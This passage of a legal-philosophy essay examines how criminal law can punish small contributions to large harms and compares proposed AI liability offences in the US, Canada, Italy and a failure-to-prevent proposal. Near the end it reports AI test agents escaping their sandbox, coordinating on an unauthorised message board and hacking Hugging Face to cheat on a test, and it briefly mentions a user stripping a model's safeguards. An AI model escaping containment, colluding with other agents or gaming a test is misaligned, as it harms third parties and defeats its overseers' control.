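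Kagan's main example is a customer buying a chicken. The butcher might order 25 more birds whenever he has sold 25, rather than one after each sale. Most purchases then change nothing. For a customer who does not know how many others will buy that day, the chance that total sales are an exact multiple of 25 is 1 in 25. If they are, 25 more birds suffer than if he had not bought one. His expected contribution is therefore one bird's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered a replacement for each sale.

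The same calculation applies to larger numbers. Suppose that every 1,000 worthless bug reports drive away one volunteer, and that each departure costs the software's users 1,000 hours. A sender who has no idea how many reports have already arrived has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing that loss:

1/1,000 × 1,000 hours = 1 hour

If sending the report gains him only a few minutes' amusement, he shouldn't send it. On this view, his act is harmful in the way a small risk is, even though it will almost certainly have no effect.

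This reasoning is less reliable when there is only one threshold, as in Kagan's example of villagers fishing in a lake where the stock will collapse if they take too many. Suppose that a bug bounty closes for good after 1,000 worthless reports, that users lose 1,000 hours as a result, and that the final total is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 2,000. The sender's report matters only if the total is exactly 1,000, so his expected harm is half an hour. If he knows that about 5,000 other people will send reports, it is practically zero. Kagan accepts this result. A customer who knew for certain that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day could buy the 67th without affecting the butcher's order, and a consequentialist would have no objection unless his example encouraged others.

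The torturers seem to present a different problem, because no single switch appears to make the pain worse. Kagan argues that such cases are impossible. When the machine is off, the victim would say he is not in pain. If each step felt exactly like the one before, he would have to say the same at every step, including the last, when he is in agony. So at least one step must feel worse than the one before it. A torturer who doesn't know which step that is risks causing the change, just as the customer risks triggering an order.

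Julia Nefsky, who calls this general difficulty the Problem of Collective Harm, disputed Kagan's argument in a 2011 reply. There may be no exact point at which discomfort becomes pain, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap of sand. The victim has to change his answer at some step, but that step need not have made him feel worse, because something else might have tipped him from "no" to "yes". Public trust may be similarly vague. People trusted their banks' messages before the fakes and not afterwards, yet there may be no particular fake that made the difference. Kagan's defenders can reply that the whole series plainly made things worse, so it would be strange to value each step at exactly zero.

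Nefsky also considers torturers who each get a noticeable benefit from turning up the machine. If each benefit outweighed a tiny increase in pain, every step might be justified on consequentialist grounds even though the result is not. *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020), a blog post, denies that this can happen. It argues that if the benefit is worth the extra pain each time, the whole series is worth it too, and if not, each torturer should refrain. This answer works if each increase in pain is bad by some definite amount, which Nefsky's argument about vagueness puts in doubt.

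Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects the appeal to expected consequences that Kagan and others make. He argues that the chance of making a difference may be far smaller than Kagan's calculation requires. A shop may routinely order too many chickens and throw some away, and its suppliers may have spare stock of their own, so a small change in sales may not affect how many chickens farms raise. If the sender of a worthless bug report had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of making users lose 1,000 hours, the expected harm would be 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds, which a few minutes' amusement might outweigh.

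Spare capacity does not always protect people this way. A small project with one exhausted volunteer may have none, and the next report could make her quit. So Kagan is right that someone who does not know how close the threshold is may be taking a real risk. As Budolfson points out, nobody can calculate that risk just by dividing the total harm by the number of contributors, so legislators would need evidence about the particular system.

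Neither of them helps much with the person who posts the 500th copy of a fraud tool, knowing that the other 499 work and will stay online. His copy almost certainly adds no danger. To call his act wrong, a legislature would have to rely on something like Parfit's principle or on a justified rule against anyone posting the tool. Even then, that might not be enough to justify punishing him.

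## Is it fair to punish a small share of a large harm?

The Harm Prevention Principle can support a ban on posting a fraud tool even though posting the 500th copy counts as doing little harm under the Harmful Conduct Principle. If legislators pass the ban, a judge will have to tell the person who posted that copy what he did wrong and how much punishment he deserves.

Climate lawyers face the same difficulty, because no single chimney or car noticeably warms the planet. In *Should contributions to climate change be criminalised?*, Pearce (2021) argues that conduct must be wrongful, but need not be harmful, to be justifiably made a crime. He concludes that contributing to climate change can be wrong under certain conditions, and considers duties that people owe to groups outside government and the duty to obey just regulations as possible sources of the wrong.

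### A fair share of restraint

Duff and Marshall suggest that citizens may have a responsibility, based partly on fairness, not to add even slightly to a serious cumulative harm such as the pollution of a river. Von Hirsch had argued similarly that it is fair to hold a contributor to account because the contributor has a duty to cooperate with everyone else.

H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people limit their own freedom by following common rules, those who benefit from this restraint owe the others the same restraint. Philosophers call this the principle of fair play. Suppose 19 developers keep their models private for four months while hospitals repair their systems, but the twentieth publishes at once and wins the customers the others gave up. Even if nobody attacks a hospital, the twentieth developer has taken advantage of the rest.

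The philosopher Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people cannot create a duty for someone merely by giving him a benefit. He imagined neighbours who set up a public-address system and take turns running it for a day. A man who has sometimes enjoyed the broadcasts from his window need not give up a day when his turn comes, because he never agreed to the scheme. The philosopher George Klosko replied that some benefits, such as national defence, are so necessary that we can presume everyone wants them. Being able to trust a message from one's bank is more like national defence than like the neighbours' broadcasts, but a pause in publishing models would be more like the broadcasts if it mainly protected the profits of established companies.

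The fair-play argument also depends on other people holding back. If half the developers ignore the pause, one more who publishes takes little unfair advantage of anyone. The argument does not cover fraud, because nobody has a fair share of fraud. Where it does apply, the wrong is selfishness towards those who followed the rule. That may deserve a penalty, but it is hard to see how it could deserve ten years in prison.

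### Permitted amounts

A duty to do one's share is vague until somebody decides how large the share is. Feinberg's pollution allowances fix its size, so all a prosecutor has to prove about a factory's smoke is that it exceeded the allowance.

Legislators could try to set allowances for the risk of releasing models. Suppose they will accept a 10 per cent chance each year that at least one of 20 developers' releases leads to a disaster. If every developer takes the same independent risk, q, then:

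1 − (1 − q)^20 = 10%, so q ≈ 0.5%

A developer whose release carried a 2 per cent risk would use up about four developers' shares. But if another 20 developers entered the business, each share would fall to about 0.26 per cent, and a company could commit an offence by doing what had been legal the year before. The risk of a release can also only be roughly estimated, unlike smoke, which inspectors can measure at the chimney. Allowances therefore suit things that officials or websites can count, such as bug reports, automated messages or new accounts.

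Somebody also has to decide how to divide the total. If a website gave every account two bug reports a week, a professional security team would quickly use up its allowance while thousands of others went unused. The website could give larger allowances to people whose earlier reports had been accurate, but newcomers might fairly complain that they had no chance to prove themselves.

Allowances don't need criminal courts either. Under the European Union's emissions trading system, a company that emits more carbon dioxide than its allowances cover pays a penalty of €100 for each excess tonne, adjusted for inflation, and must still make up the missing allowances. Ecologic Institute, summarising a book chapter, notes that European law does not generally require member states to use criminal penalties for breaches of climate mitigation laws. It adds that legislators find it hard to say which breaches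 are serious, because one source of emissions has so little effect on the climate.

### Forged money and unpaid tax

A single forged £20 note does not make people distrust money, though millions of them might. English law still allows up to 10 years in prison for forging a note intending that somebody will pass it as genuine. Forging one without lawful authority or excuse carries up to two years even if the forger never meant anyone to spend it, and reproducing part of a note without permission carries a fine. In the United States, forging currency with intent to defraud carries up to 20 years.

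These counterfeiting laws reserve their severe penalties for people who mean to cheat. Each forged note also harms somebody on its own, because whoever is left holding it loses its full value. Both facts make the laws a weaker precedent for punishing small contributions severely. The English offence that does not require intent to cheat is a better comparison for a person who posts a fraud tool as a curiosity, and its maximum sentence is a fifth as long as the one for the offence with intent.

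Tax evasion is closer to a purely cumulative harm. Hiding $5,000 from a government that collects trillions doesn't close any schools, and no taxpayer could identify her own loss. American law still allows up to five years in prison for evasion. The wrong is easy to state, because the legislature has allocated a share to each person, and the evader violates fair play by keeping hers while others pay theirs.

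American prosecutors must also prove that the evader acted wilfully. John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing tax returns after attending meetings of people who thought income tax did not apply to wages. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that he had not acted wilfully if he sincerely believed he owed nothing, even if that belief was unreasonable. A second jury still convicted him. So the law can punish a tiny share of a large loss quite severely, but only when the offender knew what he owed and refused to pay it. Unlike a taxpayer, who can look up her bill, a developer can seldom look up its share of a common risk.

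### Polluting a river

German lawyers have argued about small contributions to a large harm for 40 years, mainly over section 324 of their Criminal Code. It provides for up to five years in prison for polluting a body of water or otherwise making its properties worse. It covers only people who act without authorisation (UNODC, *Database of Legislation*), so a factory with a valid permit can lawfully discharge waste that would be a crime for a factory without one. *Umweltdelikte, §§ 324 ff. StGB* (Heinrich 2024) treats this dependence on administrative law as a general feature of German environmental crime. In effect, the water authority decides how much each polluter may discharge, and the criminal courts deal with those who ignore its limits.

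A harder case is the person who empties a bucket of chemicals into a large river. In 1986 the German lawyer Lothar Kuhlen argued that section 324 was a *Kumulationsdelikt*, or cumulation offence. On his account, the state may punish an act that neither harms nor endangers anything by itself if many such acts together would do serious damage, and if people would realistically commit that many without a ban. A work cited in *Sobre a fundamentação dos delitos cumulativos*, a Brazilian discussion, sums up this reasoning as "What if everybody did it?"

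The requirement of realism limits this argument to acts that many people would actually commit if they were legal. If everybody became a dentist, nobody would grow food, but no state needs to ban dentistry, because that will not happen. Many people will post a profitable fraud tool if the law lets them, so posting it could qualify as a cumulation offence. Publishing a student's model of medieval Latin would not qualify, because nobody is going to publish thousands more.

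Critics object that a cumulation offence punishes a person for what strangers might do. Jiménez Cabarcas (2017), in *La protección del medioambiente a través de los delitos acumulativos*, contrasts such offences with a principle of Colombian law that ties criminal liability to the effective protection of legal interests. He thinks ordinary offences of harm and endangerment can protect the environment without changing the basic rules. That would leave unpunished a person whose small contribution causes no harm or danger by itself, which he may regard as the right result.

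Other German lawyers avoid the problem by describing the harm differently. Liang reports in *環境刑法における法益保護*, a Japanese thesis on environmental crime, that the prevailing German view treats section 324 as an offence of actual harm. If the law protects the water itself, anyone who makes a stretch of it noticeably worse has already done the harm, whatever other people do, though insignificant changes do not count. Heger said in a statement to the German parliament that the section still does not properly qualify as an offence of aptitude, which requires conduct capable of causing a specified harm. He also thought that criminal liability for environmental damage should begin only at gross carelessness.

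A legislature could copy this method by declaring that a software project's system for receiving bug reports deserves protection in its own right. Anyone who noticeably clogged the system would then do harm. This is reasonable if people depend on the system, as anglers depend on a stretch of river. But a legislator who defines the protected thing narrowly enough can make any act look harmful, even putting one drop of paint in one bucket of river water, without arguing that it is.

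Hörnle (2019), in *One Masterprinciple of Criminalization*, prefers separate theories for different groups of conduct, including damage to important collective interests and violent attacks. Lawyers would then not have to treat emptying a bucket as a minor assault, but they would still have to explain why the person who emptied it deserves punishment and how far that reasoning extends. Burchard and Schmidt (2023), in *Climate Crimes*, note that a law against contributing to climate change could in theory reach people who drive an ordinary truck, make it or buy the goods it carries. They also say that environmental crimes have had poor results compared with what their supporters promised.

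### Counterfeit people

In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a 2023 article in *The Atlantic*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the law should treat AI systems that pass as human, which he called counterfeit people, like forged money. Societies have long treated forging money as a grave crime because it destroys trust that everyone relies on. Dennett argued that counterfeit people threaten something more important, self-government, because citizens can't govern themselves if they can't tell whom they are talking to. He wanted to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them along.

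Dennett modelled his proposal on the pattern of small circles on many banknotes, which photocopiers detect and will not copy. AI companies would put a similar mark in everything their systems produced, and phones and computers would detect it. Dennett wanted very severe penalties for people who removed the marks. He also wanted executives and technicians to risk spending the rest of their lives in prison under strict liability, so a prosecutor would not have to prove intent or even carelessness.

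Counterfeit money is a good analogy in one important respect, because trust in money and trust in conversation both depend on fakes being rare, and any one fake does almost no damage to either. A mark identifying a chatbot also gives the offence a clear boundary, because a chatbot that plainly identifies itself deceives nobody, just as a banknote marked "specimen" doesn't pass as real money.

In other respects money is a special case. A central bank issues every genuine note, so forgers have no lawful business to protect, and a forged note has few uses except cheating. Software that imitates people has no equivalent official issuer, and it has legitimate uses. A novelist may want a chatbot to speak as her villain, and a person with a speech impairment may want software to talk for him in a natural voice without identifying itself in every sentence. A forged note also costs somebody its face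 value, whereas an unmarked chatbot that gives correct directions to the station may harm nobody.

Strict liability is the weakest part of the proposal. A shopkeeper who unknowingly gives a customer a forged note as change is innocent in both England and the United States. If the law of counterfeit people resembled the law of counterfeit money, someone who unknowingly forwarded a chatbot's message would be innocent too, and a company whose mark failed despite careful testing would not face the same penalty as a deliberate forger. The comparison supports an offence of deliberately removing marks, or of deliberately passing off a machine as a human to cheat someone, but not life sentences for people who were not at fault.

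### "Someone else would have done it"

Someone who posts a fraud tool or a dangerous model may argue that somebody else would have done so anyway. Two gunmen could make a similar argument if they independently shot the same man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Each could truthfully say that the other's bullet would have killed the man anyway. If this excused one gunman, it would excuse both, and nobody would count as the killer. Lawyers usually avoid this result by treating each shot as a cause of the death because it was enough by itself to kill him.

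The US Supreme Court discussed such an example in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). A man had died after taking heroin and several other drugs, and experts could not say he would have lived without the heroin. The court held that the heroin's contribution to the death was not enough to make the dealer liable for it. It left open whether a dealer would be liable if his drug had been enough to kill by itself.

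Each working copy of a fraud tool could supply every fraudster, so 500 people who post it on the same night are like the gunmen. The sender of one worthless bug report is more like the dealer, since his report alone could not overwhelm the volunteers. Causation does not settle fault in either case. The gunmen wanted to kill, while a person who posts a tool may want to warn people about it.

Somebody who posts a copy a year later is more like a man who shoots a corpse. He may have meant harm, but it had already become possible without him. He can still add some danger if his copy serves as a spare. Suppose that the police try to delete every copy and have a 1 per cent chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The chance that a particular copy is the only survivor is:

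- with 10 copies, 1% × 0.99^9 ≈ 0.9%
- with 500 copies, 1% × 0.99^499 ≈ 0.007%

On these figures, the tenth copy matters over 100 times as much as the 500th, so a court could reasonably treat the two people responsible differently.

The excuse is much weaker when the other person has not acted yet. A gunman cannot defend himself by saying that another gunman was waiting to shoot the same victim. If D publishes a dangerous model and says that a rival would have published one the following week, he is relying on a prediction, and the rival might have changed its mind or might have been planning to publish only because it expected D to. If courts accepted the excuse, each of 20 developers could cite the plans of the other 19. The excuse is stronger if an equally dangerous model was already public when D uploaded his, although he may still have committed the rule-based wrong of publishing without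 a licence.

### How severe a sentence

In the earlier example, 10,000 thieves each steal $100, for a total of $1 million. If a single fraud of that size would usually earn five years in prison, sentencing every thief for the total would add up to 50,000 years, when one person who caused the same loss would serve five. If judges instead sentenced each thief for his own share, he might pay a small fine and regard it as the price of using a tool that works.

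The Supreme Court faced similar extremes in *Paroline v. United States* (2014), a case about compensation. Doyle Paroline had possessed two images of a woman's sexual abuse as a child. Thousands of other people had them too, and she asked him for her entire loss of nearly $3.4 million. The trial judge awarded her nothing, because nobody could show what loss Paroline in particular had caused, but an appeal court made him liable for all of it. The Supreme Court rejected both answers. It told judges to set an amount, neither severe nor merely token, that reflected his relative part in causing her losses, but it gave them no formula. Compensation and punishment have different purposes, but the court's objection to holding one man liable for what thousands did would be at least as strong if he faced years in prison for it.

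Sometimes the total does make an individual's conduct worse. During the English riots of August 2011, a man took bottled water worth £3.50 from a looted supermarket and received six months in prison. In *R v Blackshaw* (2011), which dealt with other offenders from the same riots, the Court of Appeal held that crimes committed as part of such disorder were aggravated and called for severe sentences. Rioters can see the disorder around them, and each makes the others bolder by being there. A fraudster working alone does not encourage anyone, so this reasoning hardly applies to him. If he sends fake warnings knowing that such warnings are making people ignore real ones, a judge might increase his sentence somewhat, but should not hold him responsible for the other 9,999 frauds.

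Judges might instead choose whatever sentence would deter others. The American economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders weigh what they gain against the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. If a thief gains $100 and the police catch 1 in 200, the fine must exceed:

$100 ÷ 1/200 = $20,000

American tax sentencing already looks beyond the offender's own share of the harm to some extent. The federal guidelines start with that share, measured by the amount of tax at stake, but under their commentary deterring other people is a primary consideration because prosecutors charge so few tax evaders.

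A $20,000 fine for a $100 theft is an exemplary sentence, one that exceeds what the offence deserves to deter other people. Immanuel Kant objected that a court must never punish a person merely as a means to someone else's good. The thief might deserve to pay a few hundred dollars, and the court takes the rest to deter others. Edwards's condition that the state punish only people who deserve it does not justify the extra $19,000 or so, because a person can deserve some punishment without deserving that much.

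A warning does not make a penalty fair, though supporters of exemplary sentences can argue that the thief knew the penalty and could have avoided it by not stealing. If a warning were enough, a state could fairly hang people for illegal parking by announcing the penalty in advance. The criminologist Norval Morris suggested that what an offender deserves sets only a rough range of penalties, within which a judge may consider deterrence. A judge who followed this approach might fine the thief $600 instead of $300. If this is too little to deter anyone, the state should catch more thieves. If it caught 1 in 4, any fine above $400 would, on average, outweigh the gain from stealing.

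Prison is especially hard to justify for someone whose own act did no harm. Jiménez Cabarcas describes a compromise proposed by the Spanish lawyer Jesús-María Silva Sánchez, who would let the state relax the usual principles of criminal law somewhat for offences that cannot lead to prison. Colombia's law does not fit this scheme because it relaxes the principles but keeps the prison terms. Duff and Marshall note that the Model Penal Code has a class of offences, called violations, for which a court can impose only a fine, forfeiture or another civil penalty. Posting the 500th copy of a fraud tool would fit this class. Pearce adds that a penalty must be proportionate both to what the offender did and to the penalty's benefit to society, and concludes that only some possible climate offences pass both tests.

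### The fraudster and the hobbyist

Punishing the fraudsters in the many-actors case requires no new theory, because each cheats his own victims and ordinary fraud law can punish him for what he took or tried to take. People who knowingly supply criminals with one of the first few copies of the tool add a real danger, and a court could sentence them for that. Those who post later copies may break a justified rule without adding much danger, so a fine is enough. People who send worthless bug reports are often mistaken rather than malicious, and a website can limit or close their accounts without calling the police.

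Others should not be offenders at all. A cheese shop that uses the same persuasive email tool to advertise honestly has done nothing wrong. A hobbyist who adapts a small public model to write limericks and uploads it for a dozen friends has usually done nothing wrong either, even if the new version is slightly better at writing fraudulent emails.

An exemption for the hobbyist is difficult to write. One that covered everyone responsible for less than 1 per cent of the harm would also cover all 500 people who posted the fraud tool, because each has a share of 0.2 per cent. A better exemption would depend on the kind of act she committed and whether she knew she was breaking a rule. The statute could require officials to warn her first, so that she would commit an offence only by leaving the model online after the warning. Even if a court later dismissed a trivial charge, the hobbyist might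 already have spent her savings on a lawyer.

Legislators can sometimes avoid the problem by concentrating on large contributors. Cöster-Kauhl, for example, examines how German criminal law should treat major emitters of greenhouse gases rather than everyone who drives a car. If 20 websites supplied 95 per cent of the downloads of a fraud tool, a law aimed at those websites could prevent most of the harm and leave hobbyists alone. Burchard and Schmidt fear that badly designed climate crimes would instead protect the most powerful polluters. A law that covered only large contributors could not help much if thousands of people contributed equally. Canato argues that when many people contribute to a risk from AI, courts often cannot trace the harm to any one of them. She would rather make those who break safety standards liable outside the criminal law.

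## What would a prosecutor have to prove?

A law meant to punish reckless developers and spare hobbyists has to define the difference between them through facts that a prosecutor can prove. Lawmakers in the United States, Canada and Italy have drafted or ordered offences aimed at people who build and supply AI. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes another offence, for companies that fail to prevent harm by their own AI systems.

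| Proposal | Conduct | Danger or harm | Fault | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing a forbidden system | The system exceeds humans in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Recklessness | 20 years in prison; dissolution for a company | In committee |
| Section 39, Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Canada) | Making a system available without lawful excuse | Its use is likely to cause serious harm to an individual, and does so | Knowledge or recklessness | Just under 5 years in prison; for a company, C$25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater | Lapsed in January 2025 |
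| Offences under Law 132 of 2025 (Italy) | Omitting safety measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI | The omission creates a concrete danger to life, safety or national security | Intent or negligence | For the government to set | The government had until October 2026 to write them |
| Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence | Developing and deploying a system | The system causes harm above a statutory threshold | None, but the company can prove that it took reasonable precautions | For the legislature to set | Proposal from August 2026 |
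| GUARD Act (US) | Designing, developing or making available a chatbot | The chatbot may draw minors into sexual conduct, or encourages suicide, self-injury or imminent violence | Knowledge or reckless disregard | $100,000 fine for each offence | Senate bill from October 2025 |

### Five ways to write the offence

Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone suffered harm. Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms are for certain company decisionmakers, and for individuals outside any company, who recklessly break the law. The case would therefore depend largely on the definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors changed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September included any system that matched or exceeded human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Their press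 release of 23 September, reprinted by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, includes only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. The earlier wording might have covered chatbots already on sale, and would have made developers responsible for models that someone else could easily modify to meet the definition.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system also counts as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A prosecutor could not prove this by having the system attempt it, so the jury would have to rely on experts' predictions. Casar told reporters that the bill also targets AI systems that build more advanced versions of themselves without human input and prohibits using AI to design nuclear and biological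 weapons (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. A prosecutor could prove a breach of this limit from a company's computing records. Engineers commonly estimate the number of operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives:

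6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

With 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 9 × 10^24, and the company could carry on. The limit is clear, but it measures size rather than danger, and Sanders and Casar's summary sets one maximum sentence for violating either the pause or the ban. An executive who recklessly trained a large, harmless translation model might face the same maximum as one who built a system capable of overthrowing the government. The bill is unlikely to become law in this form, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

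Canada's section 39, by contrast, would have required a victim. A prosecutor would have had to prove that a person made an AI system available, that they knew its use was likely to cause serious harm or were reckless about that, and that its use then caused such harm. Serious harm would have included serious psychological harm and substantial damage to an individual's property. The maximum prison term would have been five years less a day, just short of the length at which the Canadian Charter guarantees a jury trial.

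Italy's parliament took a middle course, telling the government to write one or more offences of failing to take safety measures. These would apply before anyone was hurt, but only if the failure had created a concrete danger. The government also had to consider how much control the defendant actually had over the AI system. Italian courts cannot convict anyone of these offences unless the government creates them by decree.

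Slabe models the proposed offence on the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. If someone associated with a large organisation commits fraud to benefit it, the organisation is guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud. Slabe replaces the fraudster with an AI system. The prosecutor would have to prove that the system's conduct caused enough harm and that the company had both developed and deployed it. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

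The GUARD Act is much narrower, because it concerns chatbots that endanger children or encourage people to hurt themselves or others. A later draft AI bill from the Office of Sen. Blackburn includes the GUARD Act and lists the Act's criminal prohibitions separately from companies' other duties and from a rule against minors using AI companions. This division is sensible, because letting a 17-year-old use a harmless companion is wrong only if a rule forbids it, whereas knowingly supplying a chatbot that urges children to kill themselves would be wrong without any rule.

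### What the developer knew

A prosecutor can usually prove that a developer published a model, because the upload is public. Proving what the developer was thinking is harder. The kinds of fault would apply to D, the developer in the single-release case, as follows:

- D acts with intent if it publishes the model in order to help people attack hospitals.
- D acts with knowledge if it is aware that the model can disable a hospital's network, for example because its own tests showed this.
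- D is reckless if it realises that there is a substantial risk of an attack and publishes anyway, without a good enough reason.
- D is negligent if it never considers the risk but a reasonable developer would have done so. Criminal courts often require worse carelessness than a court awarding damages would.
- Under strict liability, D is guilty whatever it knew, even if every test had shown that the model was harmless.

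Legislators also have to decide which fact the developer must have known. D might know what its model can do but not whether anyone will use it to attack a hospital. An offence of knowingly publishing a model that can disable hospital networks would cover D, but an offence of publishing a model while knowing that deaths will result would not, because American courts generally treat a person as knowing a result only if they are practically certain of it.

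Requiring proof of knowledge or recklessness can discourage testing. A developer that tests its model thoroughly learns about the dangers and produces reports that become evidence against it, whereas one that runs no tests can truthfully say that it did not know. American law deals with the worst cases by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court applied this idea from criminal law and held that the company must have believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A developer that cancelled a test because its engineers expected bad news might meet this standard, but one that failed to test out of laziness would not.

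An offence based on negligence removes much of the advantage of not testing, because a reasonable developer would have run the tests. So does an offence of omitting a required safety measure, if testing is one of the measures. Italy's instructions to its government combine the two. But negligence is a weak basis for a long sentence, since the defendant may never have chosen to endanger anyone.

If a statute does not specify a mental state, judges often have to decide which one the prosecutor must prove. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant had an unregistered rifle that could fire automatically, which made it a machine gun under federal law. He said it had never fired that way while he owned it. The statute mentioned no mental state, but the Supreme Court held that the prosecutor had to prove he knew the rifle could fire automatically, partly because he faced up to ten years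 in prison. By the same reasoning, a court would probably require proof that D knew about the features that made its model illegal.

The defendant might not have to know about the law. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors did not have to prove that a man with hand grenades knew they were unregistered. Anyone who has a grenade should expect the state to regulate it. A company that knows its model can shut down hospitals should also expect regulation, but a student who adapts a spell-checker has no reason to check for a licensing law.

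### Strict liability and the burden of proof

Slabe accepts strict liability for regulatory breaches, such as missing a reporting deadline or releasing a model without a required audit, but opposes it for serious crimes. He agrees with the Supreme Court, which has largely confined it to offences that protect public welfare and regulatory crimes with modest penalties. Convicting a company that was ready to prove it had done everything properly would weaken the condemnation that a conviction expresses. It could also deter useful work. Society loses little if fewer companies carry nuclear waste, which has one narrow purpose, but AI has a great many uses.

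A simple calculation shows how harsh strict liability could be. Suppose that 1 in 50 models that pass every reasonable test turns out to be dangerous after all. If a developer publishes ten such models, the chance that at least one of them is dangerous is:

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

Under strict liability, a careful engineer could test all ten properly and still go to prison. Supporters might reply that this threat would make developers invent better tests or publish less. But legislators who want fewer releases can ban them explicitly, so that developers know before publishing which releases are crimes.

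Slabe describes his proposed offence as negligence with the burden of proof reversed, so the company has to show that it was not careless. He argues that the company should bear this burden because it has the evidence. Suppose the jurors think it 60 per cent likely that a company's precautions were inadequate. If the prosecutor had to prove inadequacy beyond reasonable doubt, the jurors should acquit. Under Slabe's rule they should convict, because the company has not shown that its precautions were probably reasonable.

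Courts have accepted similar rules, though this one may look unfair to a defendant who is presumed innocent. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the US Supreme Court let a state require a murder defendant to prove that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance, because the absence of such a disturbance was not part of the definition of murder. The Supreme Court of Canada went further in *R v Sault Ste. Marie* (1978), a river pollution case against a city. It held that for most regulatory offences the prosecutor has to prove only that the defendant committed the forbidden act, and the defendant can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable care. In 1985 the same court ruled that a law could not make prison a possible penalty for an offence that allowed no such defence.

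Reversing the burden of proof is easier to justify in Slabe's proposal than it would be in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, because only companies can commit the offence he proposes. A wrongful conviction would do serious damage, but it would not send anyone to prison.

### Two cases

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally with reduced safeguards escaped from their isolated test environment and reached the internet. They hacked Hugging Face and at least one other company to cheat on the test. As Slabe recounts, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

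OpenAI had not released these agents to anyone, so the incident differs from the single-release case, in which A attacked hospitals with U's altered version of D's model. None of the five designs was law in the United States in July 2026, but if they had been, the likely results would have been as follows.

| Proposal | D in the single-release case | OpenAI in the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
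| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Guilty only if the model was over the capability or computing limit | The same, because developing a model is enough |
| Canada's section 39 | Probably not guilty, unless D realised that serious harm was likely | Probably not guilty |
| Italy's planned offences | Depends on which safety measures D had to take | Probably not guilty, without a clear danger to life, safety or national security |
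| Slabe's offence | Might have to prove that its precautions were reasonable | Would have to do so if the harm was above the threshold |
| GUARD Act | Not guilty | Not guilty |

D's model can attack hospitals, but it need not exceed human performance in most other domains, so it probably is not a superintelligence. D would still be guilty if it had recklessly trained the model during the pause using more than 10^25 operations. The patients' deaths would not be part of the offence, and a company that trained an equally large translation model would be in the same position as D. U probably needed very little computing power to remove the safeguards, so a prosecutor could charge U under the computing limit only if D's earlier operations counted towards U's version.

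Canada's section 39 comes closer to what went wrong. D made a system available, and someone's use of a version of it killed people. The section required the use of the system to cause the harm, and A's attack was a use, so D's lawyers could not argue that A's free choice broke the causal link. But they could argue that A had used U's system rather than D's. They would have a stronger argument that the harm was not "likely". In the earlier example, a release had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an attack that kills 10,000 people, which amounts to 10 expected deaths. A developer who knew about that chance would be taking a terrible risk, even though the attack was unlikely. To cover such cases, the drafters could have referred to a substantial and unjustified risk instead, which would let a jury consider how grave the harm might be.

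U is at greater risk of conviction under section 39 than D. U knew that his version answered requests that D's model had refused, and if hundreds of criminals were looking for such a tool, he may have realised that serious harm was likely. He might claim a lawful excuse if he had published it for security researchers, but a court would want to know why he had not sent it to them privately.

Under the Italian design, the prosecutor would have to identify a safety measure that D omitted. D included safeguards, but U removed them. If the rules required developers to test whether strangers could easily remove the safeguards, and D had skipped that test, negligence would be enough. If the rules required only that the model refuse dangerous requests on the day of publication, D complied. D's lack of control over the model by the time A attacked would be a poor excuse, because D gave up control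 by publishing the weights.

The conduct element of Slabe's offence is an AI system's conduct, which fits an agent that breaks into a network by itself. The offence less clearly covers a model that writes a program for A to run. Slabe elsewhere refers to harm that the system "materially contributed to". If the statute used those words, D would be at risk of conviction and would have to persuade a jury that it was reasonable to publish weights whose safeguards anyone could remove. U would not be liable if he acted alone, because the offence applies only to companies.

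Slabe's proposal fits the Hugging Face incident much better, because he defines deployment to include a company's internal use of a system. The first dispute would be about the amount of harm. Slabe describes the damage as contained, so a high threshold for harm might exclude the incident that prompted his proposal, while a low one might bring every minor software fault to court. Hugging Face did not sue but formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry.

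If the harm was great enough, OpenAI would have to defend its precautions. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. OpenAI could fairly say that testers often have to reduce a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, but this makes it more important to secure and monitor the test environment.

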